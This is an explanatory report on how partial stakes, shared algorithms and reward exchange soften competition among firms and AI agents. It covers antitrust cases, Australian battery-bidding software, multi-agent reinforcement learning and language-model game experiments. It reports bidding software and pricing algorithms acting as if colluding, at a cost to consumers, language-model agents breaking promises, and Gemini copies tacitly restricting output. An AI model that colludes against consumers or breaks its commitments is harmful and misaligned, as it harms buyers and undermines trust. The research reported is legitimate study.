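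In August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case proceed, as ThinkAdvisor reported in *BlackRock State Street Vanguard must face antitrust suit* (2025). According to the Climate Litigation Database's record of *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, he found "dozens of specific examples" in the complaint to support the theory that the managers pressed companies to produce less. At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations, if true, would break the law, so the ruling is not evidence that investors caused the fall in output.

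Vanguard settled in February 2026. It paid $29.5 million, denied doing anything unlawful and accepted "Passivity Commitments" for five years. It will not urge companies to reduce carbon emissions, and it will not sell or threaten to sell shares to make a company act. It must vote and meet with companies solely to seek "the best long-term investment returns for investors in each fund".

These terms address active pressure but could leave the passive channels intact. An investor in a fund that holds shares in every coal producer earns the best return when the producers' combined profit is highest. A fund could fully comply with the agreement while staying silent about competition or approving executive pay that doesn't reward it.

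BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the case, which State Street called "baseless and without merit" (Insurance Journal, *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million*, 2026). In March 2026 the two firms asked the court to remove some of the claims, arguing that electricity buyers were too distant from the coal market. The states opposed this in April, saying that only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages for indirect purchasers (MLex, *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation*, 2026).

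Texas may not continue to lead the suit. *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nathan Johnson, who won the election for state attorney general in November 2026, intends to review all of his predecessor's lawsuits. The other states could continue without Texas. Even if they won, the result would provide little evidence about whether shared ownership by itself softens competition, because their case rests on pressure and an agreement.

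### A stake that brought rivals together

Delivery Hero, a food delivery company based in Berlin, bought a direct minority stake in its Spanish competitor Glovo in July 2018 and took full control four years later. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the two companies a total of €329 million for using that stake to run a cartel before the takeover. Both companies admitted taking part.

The Commission found that the two companies had agreed not to recruit each other's employees, exchanged confidential commercial information and divided up national markets. They removed existing overlaps and agreed which of them would enter markets where neither was active. This was the first time the Commission had penalised the anticompetitive use of a minority stake in a competitor.

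Owning part of a competitor isn't illegal in itself under European law. The Commission objected because the stake had given the two companies occasions to meet, and had given Delivery Hero access to Glovo's information and some influence over its decisions. It didn't object to the income from the stake. A passive claim on the same share of Glovo's profit would have produced the same λ without any of these effects. The case is therefore poor evidence about profit weights, but it shows that a stake that carries influence can end competition in ways that couldn't be predicted from its size.

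### Shared software without shared owners

Rivals can also act as if they cared about each other's profits when neither has a claim on the other's. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, looked for this among large batteries connected to Australia's main electricity grid. The batteries store cheap power during the day and sell it in the evening. Every five minutes they offer electricity in up to ten price bands, and the market operator accepts the cheapest offers that cover demand. All sellers in a region receive the price of the most expensive offer the operator needs.

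Most battery owners leave the bidding to software from an outside provider and probably seldom override it. Eschenbaum identified the provider for 42 batteries. Two systems, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, ran about two thirds of those batteries' capacity, often for owners who compete with each other.

Bids for batteries with the same provider tended to rise and fall together, but that alone doesn't show that the software bid for each battery in a way that protected the others' profits. If two batteries have the same forecast of an evening shortage, the software should bid a higher price for both, even if it serves each owner separately.

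Eschenbaum therefore examined battery capacity that hadn't sold because it was offered just above the market price. He lowered the offer price of 10%, 25% or 50% of it to the market price, then reran the auction with a program that closely reproduces the real one. The battery would sell more, but the market price would fall, reducing other batteries' revenue. Its owner would also have less stored energy to sell later, so Eschenbaum estimated the value of that energy and subtracted it from the gain.

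If the original bid was the best available, no such change should satisfy the software's objective better. On average, that requires

owner's gain + λ × change in profit of other owners with the same software ≤ 0.

Suppose a battery could earn its owner another $100 by selling more, but this would cost other owners who use the same software $150. Software that served only the battery's owner would sell more. Holding back makes sense only if λ, the weight on the other owners' profits, is at least two thirds. Eschenbaum applied this reasoning to more than 46,000 hypothetical changes to evening energy bids and looked for the λ between 0 and 1 that left the fewest and smallest missed gains.

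When either provider ran between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price, its estimated weight was at least 0.75 and mostly 1, the highest value the test allowed. Below 30% there was no sign of a positive weight, although the sample was large enough to reveal one. Above 70% a single owner usually dominated, which left too few cases to test. These percentages count only batteries. Gas and hydroelectric plants compete in the same auctions, so a provider with 30% of the batteries has a much smaller share of the whole market.

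The batteries that shared software explained the bids better than any of 500 placebo groups, which Eschenbaum assembled from batteries with other providers and other owners and matched to the real groups by number and capacity. He made this comparison because any battery near the market price loses money when the price falls, so unrelated batteries might have explained the restraint equally well. To test whether the method finds a weight where one should exist, he also estimated how much owners valued the profits of their own other batteries, and got about 1, as expected.

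The pattern is less likely to come from bids that look like mistakes only in hindsight, because it was strongest in bids submitted within fifteen minutes of the auction, when forecasts are most accurate, and vanished in bids made more than an hour ahead. Hidden costs, such as battery wear, are also a less likely explanation. In all but one of the ranges Eschenbaum tested, they would have to be at least as large as the biggest error he expected in his estimate of the value of stored energy.

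Even the best-fitting weight accounts for at most about a third of the squared missed gains, which leaves much of the bidding unexplained. Eschenbaum inferred the weight from bids without seeing the software's code, so his evidence shows that the batteries behaved as if they shared profits, but not whether anyone designed them to.

The behaviour cost consumers about 5.5 million Australian dollars a year, of which he attributes 3.1 million to Tesla's software and 2.4 million to Fluence's. It typically raised the price by $1.28 per megawatt-hour. This may be an underestimate, because he changed one battery's bids at a time and held the others fixed. The cost could grow as more batteries join the grid.

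An analysis based on ownership would have missed all of this. On average, the provider's capacity near the market price belonged to 2.2 separate firms, and 83% of the effect on other batteries' profits fell on firms other than the one holding back. As an example outside electricity, Eschenbaum cites Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), who found that a pricing algorithm used by competing landlords took account of their joint profits.

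### Agents that share a model

A provider could cause such behaviour without intending to. Suppose both firms in the quantity game buy the same program, and its provider looks for the single output rule that earns the average customer the most. If both firms produce q, each earns q × (120 − 2q). This is highest when q is 30, which makes their combined output 60, the monopoly level. The provider has considered only what a customer earns, but the firms behave as if λ were 1. A firm choosing for itself would produce 45 if it knew its rival would produce 30. This may not be what happened in Australia, and it wouldn't by itself explain why the effect appeared only above 30%.

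Two AI agents run by the same model or provider might likewise protect each other's payoffs because someone trained or adjusted them together, even if neither had agreed to anything or held any claim on the other. If they already maximised their joint total, exchanging quarter stakes would not change their behaviour. An observer who saw both the contract and the agents' restraint could easily attribute the restraint to the contract when it came from the shared model.

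Agents that are built and run separately fit the simple theory better than large companies do. If an agent chooses its own actions and receives the income from its own stake, as the participants in the price experiment did, the owner and the decision-maker are the same, so no manager has to be persuaded or given a bonus to act on the owner's interests. But if a company holds the stake and trains its agent only on the profit from the agent's own work, the company would have a λ of one third while its agent would have a λ of zero, like the chief executive paid in her own firm's shares.

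## What happens when learning agents exchange shares of reward?

Researchers have tested reward exchange on artificial agents that learn by trial and error. Agents that start out selfish learn to cooperate if they exchange enough of their reward, but a quarter is often too little, especially in larger groups.

### How much do they have to exchange?

Under reward exchange among n agents that each keep a fraction s of their reward, agent i ends up with

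s × rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards),

so the weight it puts on each of the others is

λ = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s).

If each agent gives up a quarter of its reward, λ is one third between two agents but only 0.06 among seven, because each of the seven splits its quarter among the six others.

Willis and colleagues call a game a social dilemma if it meets three conditions. The group's total reward always rises when an agent cooperates instead of defecting. But each agent can earn more by defecting, at least against some choices by the others. And every agent prefers everyone cooperating to everyone defecting.

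The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation is still its best choice whatever the others do. A high s* means a small exchange is enough. With n agents, s* can't be lower than 1/n, because an agent that keeps 1/n receives an equal part of the group's total and so gains from anything that raises the total.

In a prisoner's dilemma where a defector gains 1 and a cooperator gives the other player 3, both players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting when each gives the other a quarter of its reward. The threshold s* for the share each player keeps is therefore 3/4.

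| Choices | Rewards before the exchange | Rewards after exchanging a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| One defects, the other cooperates | 4 for the defector, 0 for the cooperator | 3 for the defector, 1 for the cooperator |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

In general, if cooperating lowers a player's own reward by d and raises the other player's by c, then s* = c/(c + d). So s* is 4/5 in the coin game and 2/3 in the version where a coin was worth only two to the receiver.

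Willis and colleagues find the same s* of 2/3 for chicken and the stag hunt when these games are built from the same rewards of 3 and 1. In chicken, a player wants to defect if the other cooperates, but both do worst if both defect. In the stag hunt, a player wants to cooperate if the other does, but loses by cooperating alone. Exchanging slightly more than a third of rewards makes cooperating the better choice in both games, whatever the other player does. The s* standard requires this even in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium without any exchange, because players who doubt each other may never reach that equilibrium.

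### Giving shares to the right agents

Suppose that when an agent cooperates, it loses 1 unit of reward and the others gain 3, divided equally among them. Cooperating benefits the agent if λ exceeds one third, however many agents there are. But the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep falls from 3/4 with two agents to 3/5 with three and 1/4 with ten, because each has to hold a share of every other agent's reward.

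Equal exchange can waste reward if agents affect only some of the others. Willis and colleagues therefore also let each agent give different shares to different agents. A transfer matrix lists these shares. The entry tᵢⱼ in row i and column j is the fraction of agent i's reward that goes to agent j, and each row adds up to 1. Agent i's final reward comes from column i:

t₁ᵢr₁ + t₂ᵢr₂ + … + tₙᵢrₙ.

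Two games with three agents show the difference between equal exchange and letting agents choose whom to pay. In the first, a cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the other two. In the second, the agents form a ring, and a cooperator gives 3 to the next agent only. Under equal exchange, s* is 3/5 in both games. If the agents can choose whom to pay, they can keep at most 3/5 in the first game but up to 3/4 in the ring. The matrix for the ring is below.

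| | To agent 1 | To agent 2 | To agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From agent 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| From agent 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| From agent 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Agent 3's cooperation benefits agent 1, so agent 1 gives agent 3 a quarter of its reward. Giving agent 2 a share would achieve nothing, because agent 2 can't affect agent 1's reward.

A linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints that involve only sums and fixed multiples, finds the smallest sufficient transfers for any such game. It chooses the matrix that makes z as large as possible, where

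- every agent keeps at least z of its own reward, so tᵢᵢ ≥ z;
- every entry lies between 0 and 1, and every row adds up to 1;
- for every agent i and every combination of choices by the others, Σₖ tₖᵢ × Δₖ ≥ 0, where Δₖ is the change in agent k's reward when agent i cooperates instead of defecting.

The last condition means that cooperating never lowers an agent's final reward. Each additional agent doubles the number of combinations, and it roughly tripled the time needed to solve one test game, which rose from 0.02 seconds with eight agents to 86 seconds with seventeen. With thirty agents, the table of rewards alone would contain about 30 billion numbers.

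How much the agents gain by choosing who receives their reward depends on who affects whom. In a ring of any size, each agent can keep 3/4 of its own reward. If all the agents affect each other but the effect halves with each step around a circle, the share each can keep falls towards 3/7 as the group grows. At that limit, each agent gives 2/7 to each of its two nearest neighbours and nothing to the others. But if one agent deals with nine others who deal only with it, choosing recipients doesn't raise the smallest share kept above 1/4, because the central agent has to give all nine a reason to cooperate.

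Equal exchange can also fail when the best outcome requires identical agents to behave differently. Willis and colleagues describe a game in which three agents do best if exactly two of them cooperate. An equal exchange can make all three such outcomes equilibria, but it doesn't determine which agent should defect. The agents could agree on that in advance and use unequal transfers to enforce it, though at least one would keep no more than 3/11 of its own reward.

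### Seven agents in a shared orchard

These games involve one choice and a known table of rewards. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates s* for games from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated environments for studying how groups of agents behave. In the Melting Pot games, agents move around a map for 2,000 steps and have to learn by practice what counts as cooperation.

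In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from six patches. Apples grow back faster when more remain in the patch, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. In Clean Up, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning it earns no reward, and an agent that is cleaning can't pick apples.

The researchers first trained each agent only on its own reward, starting with one agent on the map and gradually adding the others. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four left enough apples for the patches to regrow, but groups of five to seven stripped them. An agent that takes an apple keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the loss from slower regrowth, and that part shrinks as the group grows.

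The researchers then introduced reward exchange and lowered s in steps, continuing training at each step. They took s* to be the largest share at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total at any step. The table shows the average totals near s*.

| Share each agent keeps | Weight on each co-player | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
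| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |

They estimate that s* is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. A weight of about 0.4 on each co-player was therefore enough in Commons Harvest, and about 0.5 was enough in Clean Up. The weight of one third from the quarter exchange was too small in both games, even though seven agents must each give away two thirds of their reward to reach it.

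The estimates are rough because they rest on five training runs per game. In Clean Up, there was a 6% chance of seeing a gap this large between weights of 0.4 and 0.5 by luck, and the researchers had set their threshold at 10%. At the more usual 5%, a weight of 0.4 would have counted as enough in Clean Up too.

The exchange also changed how the agents divided the work. Before the exchange, in one recorded run of Clean Up, three agents cleaned the river at the start, left to pick apples as soon as some appeared, and came back only when the apples ran out. After training with the exchange, one of the three cleaned full time. It picked no apples, and all its reward came from its share of what the others picked.

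### Why sharing everything may be worse

In theory, agents that share all rewards equally should do at least as well as agents that share only part of them, since each agent then gains most when the total is highest. Willis and colleagues tested this with new agents that had only practised alone. These agents failed to cooperate without any exchange. They cooperated with equal shares, but in both games they did best when they kept the larger share s*.

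This is probably because partial exchange makes learning easier. An agent with an equal share of everything gets the same reward for its own apple as for anyone else's, so it struggles to learn which of its actions helped (the credit assignment problem). It may also become lazy, because it gets rewarded whether or not it works. An agent with a weight of 0.4 still gets two and a half times as much for an apple it picks as for one that another agent picks. The evidence that partial exchange is better is only suggestive, because the differences among the higher weights in the first set of runs could have been due to chance.

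*SocialJax* (2025), a collection of similar games built for faster training, gives the same two reasons why a common reward can hinder agents. All of its games required some exchange of reward for a good outcome. Coop Mining required the least, with an exchange ratio of 0.25.

OpenAI had used partial reward sharing earlier, between teammates instead of rivals. In 2018 it trained OpenAI Five, a group of five agents, to play the video game Dota 2. A setting called "team spirit" controlled how much weight the team's average reward had relative to each agent's own, and OpenAI raised that weight as training went on.

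The new agents in Commons Harvest and Clean Up also learned to cooperate, though more slowly, when they kept slightly more than s*. The measured s* therefore seems to be the level at which agents can escape selfish habits they have already learned. Agents may need to exchange less if they do so before those habits form, but the researchers warn that some groups might then still settle into selfish behaviour.

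Even with a full exchange of shares, the agents didn't learn to coordinate well. Seven agents in Commons Harvest never matched the total that one agent could collect alone. With equal shares, all seven would have received more reward if six had stood idle in a corner while the seventh collected, but they didn't discover this.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, the total reward fell slightly as the agents exchanged more, even though the game looks like a social dilemma. Five agents choose among mushrooms of different colours. A red one gives 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2, divided equally among all five. A blue one gives 3, divided among everyone except the eater. An agent therefore gets 1 from eating a red mushroom and only 0.4 from eating a green one, although the green one gives the group more.

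This is because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green ones leaves more green ones for the others, and receives a fifth of the reward each time they eat one. Green is therefore the better choice even for a selfish agent that looks far enough ahead. Agents that first trained alone discovered this, since a lone agent gets the full 2 from a green mushroom, but agents that trained with four others from the start didn't and ate almost nothing but red. So a group can behave selfishly because its members learn badly, and giving them shares of each other's rewards won't correct that.

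### When agents trade the shares themselves

In these experiments the researchers fixed the shares, but in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) the agents could choose them. Two agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each lost 1 if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, it lost nothing and the other lost 3. The experiment had five versions.

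| Version | What the agents learned | Combined reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Both defect | −4 |
| Rewards always split equally | Both cooperate | −2 |
| Rewards split only if both choose to share that round | Both defect | −4 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 50% | Both cooperate | −2 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 10% | Both cooperate | −2 |

Optional sharing failed because an agent did best by refusing to share and defecting in the same round. When agents traded shares instead, each chose in every round whether to cooperate and whether to buy back its own shares or acquire more of the other's. They swapped shares one for one, and only if both wanted the same change, so neither could withdraw from an exchange alone. This may be why trading succeeded. With blocks of 50%, learning took a long time, and the agents drifted into mutual defection before escaping it.

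When the agents traded in blocks of 10%, they settled on keeping about 40% of their own rewards and holding 60% of each other's, which gives a λ of 1.5. This is more than they needed to sustain cooperation. Defecting gains a player 1 and reduces the other player's reward by 2, so cooperating is better once λ exceeds one half, which requires exchanging just over a third of rewards. The market led the agents to cooperate, but they had no incentive to stop at the smallest exchange that would sustain cooperation.

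Kölle and colleagues also tried a small version of Clean Up in which one agent started beside the river and the other beside the apples. Without sharing, their combined reward stayed very low. When they always split their rewards equally, the agent by the river learned to clean and the other learned to pick apples. In a third version, before play, each agent proposed how much of its own reward to keep. Both then kept the higher of the two proposed shares, so either agent could block the exchange by proposing 100%. They still learned to divide the work, although their combined reward reached only about 11 and may not have been stable. In a version with three agents, one learned to clean only when the agents could hold shares.

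D3C, a method that Gemp and colleagues published in 2022, also lets agents adjust their shares during training, but the agents calculate the adjustments instead of trading. While learning how to play, they also learn a matrix of shares in each other's losses. As Willis and colleagues describe it, the method is meant to bring the worst equilibrium closer to the best possible outcome while keeping transfers small. Because it balances these two aims, it can stop short of full cooperation, and its results in more complex games suggest that it did.

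### Language models and contracts

The agents in Melting Pot learn everything from their rewards. An agent built on a large language model can instead read a description of the game and reason about it, so it might respond to a stake in another agent's reward without any training on the game. It might also cooperate or defect for reasons unrelated to its payoff.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points. Five defected almost every time, but GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

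They then added arrangements that make cooperation possible for selfish players. The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved, first with all six equally common and then after simulated selection made the higher-earning models more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Playing the same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
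| A mediator that can play on the models' behalf | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Under the contract arrangement, each model proposes a set of payments between the players, the models vote on the proposals, and the winning proposal takes effect if every player accepts it. Selection made cooperation rarer when there was no arrangement. With an arrangement, cooperation became almost universal, mainly because selection removed the models that used the arrangements badly.

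These contracts differ from stakes because they pay for particular actions. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues use, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If two players agreed that anyone who defects pays the other 2, each would do better by cooperating, whatever the other did. If they instead exchanged a quarter of their rewards, both would still defect, because cooperation in this game requires a λ above one half.

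Players can pay each other as much as they like for actions, but they must be able to specify and observe those actions. This is easy with two possible moves and much harder in an open-ended task. Willis and colleagues make this argument in favor of reward exchange, which requires only one agreement before play begins, although the agents must still be able to measure each other's rewards.

The near-universal defection may also depend on the models and on what the researchers told them. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), some models never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and others cooperated far more often than people, who cooperate in 20% to 50% of cases. None of the models fell within that range. A stake can't induce cooperation in a model that already cooperates, so an experiment on stakes would first need to measure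 each model's behaviour without them.

### Contracts that models write for themselves

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) gave language models a longer task and let them negotiate in their own words. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares and use up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each chip left over earns 5 more. Each model played against a copy of itself.

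In the main version, players could make non-binding promises to pay for each other's steps. On average, they broke 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model.

Before play, the models could also negotiate a contract that listed which squares each would pay for, and a computer program enforced it. These contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, the weaker player earned 68% more than without a contract, and the stronger player did no better or worse.

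The form of the contract mattered as much as having one. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% of the time with a contract written as a program. When the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it, they succeeded only 46% of the time. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but players with the ordinary-language version made fewer deals afterwards, often reasoning that the contract already covered what they needed.

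Wyse and colleagues also tested a contract that comes closest to a stake. Each player could promise to give the other up to 20 points on reaching its own goal. If both promise 5 of their 20 points, each keeps 15 for finishing and gets 5 when the other finishes, a ratio of one third, as in the quarter exchange. But the promise is a fixed sum that leaves out the value of unused chips. A player who spends one chip to help the other finish gives up 5 points and gets 5 back, so helping would leave it no better off. On boards where one player was stronger, 39% of the models' contracts gave points to only one player, which makes them more like a one-sided stake than an exchange.

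### Has anyone tested stakes between language models?

No published experiment seems to have given language-model agents standing shares of each other's rewards. The closest experiments train models on a common reward. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), half of each agent's reward comes from the team's success and the rest from correct answers, so the agents share a team reward but have no claim on what their partners earn separately.

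In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards, which amounts to a λ of 1, became cooperative. Agents trained with a different method cooperated with each other and with reliable cooperators but defected against a player that always defected. A fixed λ of 1 doesn't protect against such a player, because an agent that values the other's reward as much as its own does best to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma even if the other player never does.

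Language models can also act for a while as though they held stakes in each other when they hold none. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had two copies of Google's Gemini Pro play a repeated quantity game and calculated the weight on the other's payoff that would explain each round's choices. Without cooperation, each player produces 5 units and earns 25. They do best together when each produces 3.75 and earns 28.1.

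Both models began with an output of 5, which implies a weight of 0. One cut its output in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75, which implies a weight of 1. When the researchers made one model raise its output, the other's weight dropped to 0 at once, then recovered after the first model lowered its output. The weight fell to 0.6 near the end of the game and to 0 in the final round.

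This cooperation depended heavily on the instructions. Models that were told to consider only the current round settled at the ordinary equilibrium. In a related bidding game, Yao and colleagues told the models they would all profit if they lowered their bids together, and suggested how to signal cooperation and punish a player who exploited it.

Two agents that had exchanged quarter stakes, and did nothing else to reward or punish each other, would each produce 4.5 units and earn 27 in every round. They would earn less than the Gemini players did at their most cooperative, but they would still limit their output in the final round, when there is no later round in which to reciprocate. The Gemini players' output in the last round would show that they hadn't merged their goals, though a researcher who watched only the fifth round might conclude that they had.

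## Would self-interested agents agree to exchange stakes?

In the quantity game with two firms, exchanging quarter stakes raises each firm's profit from 1,600 to 1,728, so both gain by agreeing to it. But neither firm would buy such a stake on its own at a fair price. If a third firm competes with them, even the exchange leaves both partners worse off, because the third firm takes much of the business they give up.

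### Buying a stake in a rival

In the earlier example of a one-sided stake, the first firm acquires a claim on a quarter of the second's profit, and their operating profits become about 1,428 and 1,904. The claim pays the first firm 476. If the claim also costs 476, the first firm ends up with 1,428, which is 172 less than it earned before the deal. If the claim costs only 400, a quarter of what the second firm earned before the deal, the first firm still loses 96.

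David Flath argued in 1991 that firms have a reason to buy silent interests (passive stakes) in their rivals only if they compete on price and sell differentiated products, as de Haas (2019) reports in *Endogenous choice of minority shareholdings*. A firm that pays full value for a stake gets back in income only what it paid, so it gains only if the stake makes its own business more profitable. A one-sided stake never does this when firms compete on quantity, or when they compete on price with identical products.

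With differentiated products, buying a stake at full value can be profitable because the rival responds to the buyer's higher price by raising its own. In the earlier price example with k = 1, a quarter stake raises the buyer's operating profit by 7. The best stake to buy at full value is about 26%, because a larger one would lead the buyer to raise its price too far. This is one reason a firm might want a minority stake instead of the whole company. If the rival doesn't know about the purchase, it keeps its old price, and the buyer loses 6 instead of gaining 7.

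In the quantity game, each firm would rather bet against its rival, because a firm that profits from its rival's losses will produce more, which leads the rival to produce less. If each firm separately chooses the bet that suits it best, at fair odds and with both bets visible, each earns only 1,350. Each also ends up with a λ of −1/3, which is the same size as the λ from the quarter exchange but has the opposite sign.

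The one-sided purchase raises the two firms' joint profit by 132, so a lower price can make it worthwhile. The buyer gains if it pays less than 304. A sole owner of the second firm would gain by selling the quarter for more than 172, since the sale makes the other three quarters more valuable. But if the second firm belongs to many small investors, each would rather keep their own shares and let the others sell cheaply, so nobody sells for less than full value. De Haas relates this to the free-rider problem in takeovers that Grossman and Hart described in 1980. In a mutual exchange, each firm instead pays with a stake in itself and benefits from the other's restraint.

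A controlling shareholder may profit from buying a stake in a rival even when this hurts the firm they control. Suppose someone controls the first firm with 10% of its shares and personally buys 10% of the second at its old value of 160. This shareholder now weighs the two firms' profits equally (λ = 1) and does best to stop production at the first firm, which leaves the second with the monopoly profit of 3,600. The shareholder loses 160 on the first firm and gains 200 on the second, while the first firm's other owners lose 1,440. Charléty, Fagart and Souam find that the controlling shareholder gains from such purchases at the expense of minority shareholders in one or both firms. Denicolo and Panunzi, in *Strategic Stake Acquisitions in Rival Firms*, find that a personal purchase softens competition more than a purchase through the firm and lets the controller avoid sharing the gains, but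 the controller can lose their position because of the conflict with minority shareholders.

The threat of a fine can also make stakes attractive. With the expected fine of 100 per period from the earlier example, two colluding firms would each net 1,700, less than the 1,728 each could earn by exchanging quarter stakes and competing. De Haas shows that firms may buy stakes for this reason.

Firms do buy minority stakes in rivals. *The Anti-Competitive Effects of Minority Stake Acquisitions* (Nain and Wang, 2012) found that prices and margins rose after these purchases, especially in industries that are hard to enter. This fits the theory, though firms may also have bought stakes where they already expected prices to rise.

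### When a third firm competes

With three firms in the quantity game, each produces 30 and earns 900. If two of them exchange quarter stakes, each cuts its output to 25.7, and the third firm expands to 34.3. The price rises, but the partners sell so much less that their profits fall to about 882 each. The third firm's profit rises to about 1,176.

This is a partial version of the merger paradox. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, showed that a merger between firms that choose quantities can reduce their joint profit. If the two partners merged fully, they would earn 1,600 together instead of 1,800, and the third firm would earn 1,600 alone. With five firms that earn 400 each, even a merger of four would leave their joint profit unchanged. The quarter exchange costs each partner 18, compared with 100 for a merger, because the partners reduce their output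 less.

Price competition reverses the result. The table adds a third firm to the price example with k = 1, and each firm's sales now depend on how its price compares with the other two firms' average price. In the last row, each firm gives a fifth of its earnings to each of the others, so λ is one third between every pair.

| Arrangement | Quantities: each partner | Quantities: third firm | Prices: each partner | Prices: third firm |
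|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stakes | 900 | 900 | 1,067 | 1,067 |
| Two firms exchange quarters | 882 | 1,176 | 1,082 | 1,095 |
| All three exchange | 1,102 | 1,102 | 1,125 | 1,125 |

When two firms that have exchanged stakes raise their prices, some of their customers move to the third firm, which responds by raising its own price. That brings some customers back and makes the price increase profitable for the partners. Deneckere and Davidson (1985) showed the same for full mergers in *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition*. The third firm still gains more than the partners do, without giving anything up.

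The last row shows that the third firm would rather join the exchange than stay out under price competition, where it earns 1,125 instead of 1,095, but would rather stay out under quantity competition. The preference for staying out holds for every λ above 0, because the firm's profit from staying out is (1 + λ)²/(1 + 2λ) times its profit from joining, which is always more than 1.

Reitman (1994), in *Partial Ownership Arrangements and the Potential for Collusion*, shows that stakes can raise every firm's profit, but that when more than two identical firms choose quantities, no arrangement is individually rational for all its participants. Reitman also varies how each firm expects its rivals to react to a change in its output. If those expectations make competition fiercer than in the ordinary quantity game, some arrangements are individually rational for all participants, whatever the number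 of firms.

Papadopoulos (2021) is more optimistic, finding that cross-shareholding among three of five firms can be profitable when a merger of the same three wouldn't be. It argues that dividends from rivals make up for lost sales. But every dividend one partner receives comes out of another partner's profit, so dividends can't make the partners better off as a group. If each of the three partners owns 25% of each of the other two, each partner's total profit, including dividends, rises from 400 to 750, but its operating profit falls from 400 to 375. Its outside owners, who hold the remaining half of its shares, also receive 375.

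An investor with shares in all three firms could still favour the deal that hurts the two partners, because the three firms' combined profit rises from 2,700 to about 2,939. Someone who owns 10% of each gains 24. Azar and Tzanaki, in *Common Ownership and Merger Control Enforcement*, suggest that common ownership may help explain why firms agree to mergers that seem unprofitable. Antón, Azar and colleagues (2019) cite evidence that rivals outside a merger gain from it on average. *Beyond the Target*, a 2021 study of acquisitions, found that when buyers' share prices fell on the announcement of a deal, gains on stakes in rivals offset most of the average shareholder's loss. Funds that owned more of those rivals were also more likely to vote for the acquisition. They may have had other reasons, but the deals weren't necessarily mistakes from their point of view.

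An all-or-nothing contract would change the third firm's choice in the quantity game. If the exchange took effect only after all three firms had signed, each would earn 1,102 if all signed and 900 if any refused, so all three would have reason to sign.

### Why one-sided promises can fail

Individual promises to reward others for cooperating do not reliably replace a joint contract. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; published 2005) models such promises in two stages. Players first announce binding payments that depend on what everyone does, and then play the game. They often fail to cooperate, even though everyone knows the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write or enforce.

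In the main example, two players can each contribute to a shared good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player, and the second is worth another 3 to each. Each player ends up with 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player loses 1 and the other gains 4.

Suppose each promises the other 2 for contributing. Both are then willing to contribute, but the first player can do better by instead promising to pay the second slightly more than 1 for every contribution either of them makes. The second player now gains by contributing, but the first does not, because it would have to pay the second for its own contribution too. The second contributes alone, and the first ends up with almost 3 instead of 2.

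The second player could try the same thing. They can't both get 3, because the most they can earn together is 4, and Jackson and Wilkie prove that no pair of fixed promises leads both to contribute in equilibrium. This is because the first contribution creates a joint gain of 3 and the second a joint gain of only 1, so a player earns more by buying the other's contribution than by matching it. In the prisoner's dilemma that Willis and colleagues use, cooperation by one player is worth the same whatever the other does. Jackson and Wilkie give a game with exactly those payoffs as an example where one-sided promises can sustain cooperation.

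The quantity game is closer to the shared good, since the first cuts in output raise joint profit the most. With no other promises in place, one firm could pay its rival 576 to produce nothing, sell 72 units itself and keep 2,880, compared with 1,800 from an equal share of the monopoly profit. Both firms have this incentive, so promises of payment can't support the monopoly outcome.

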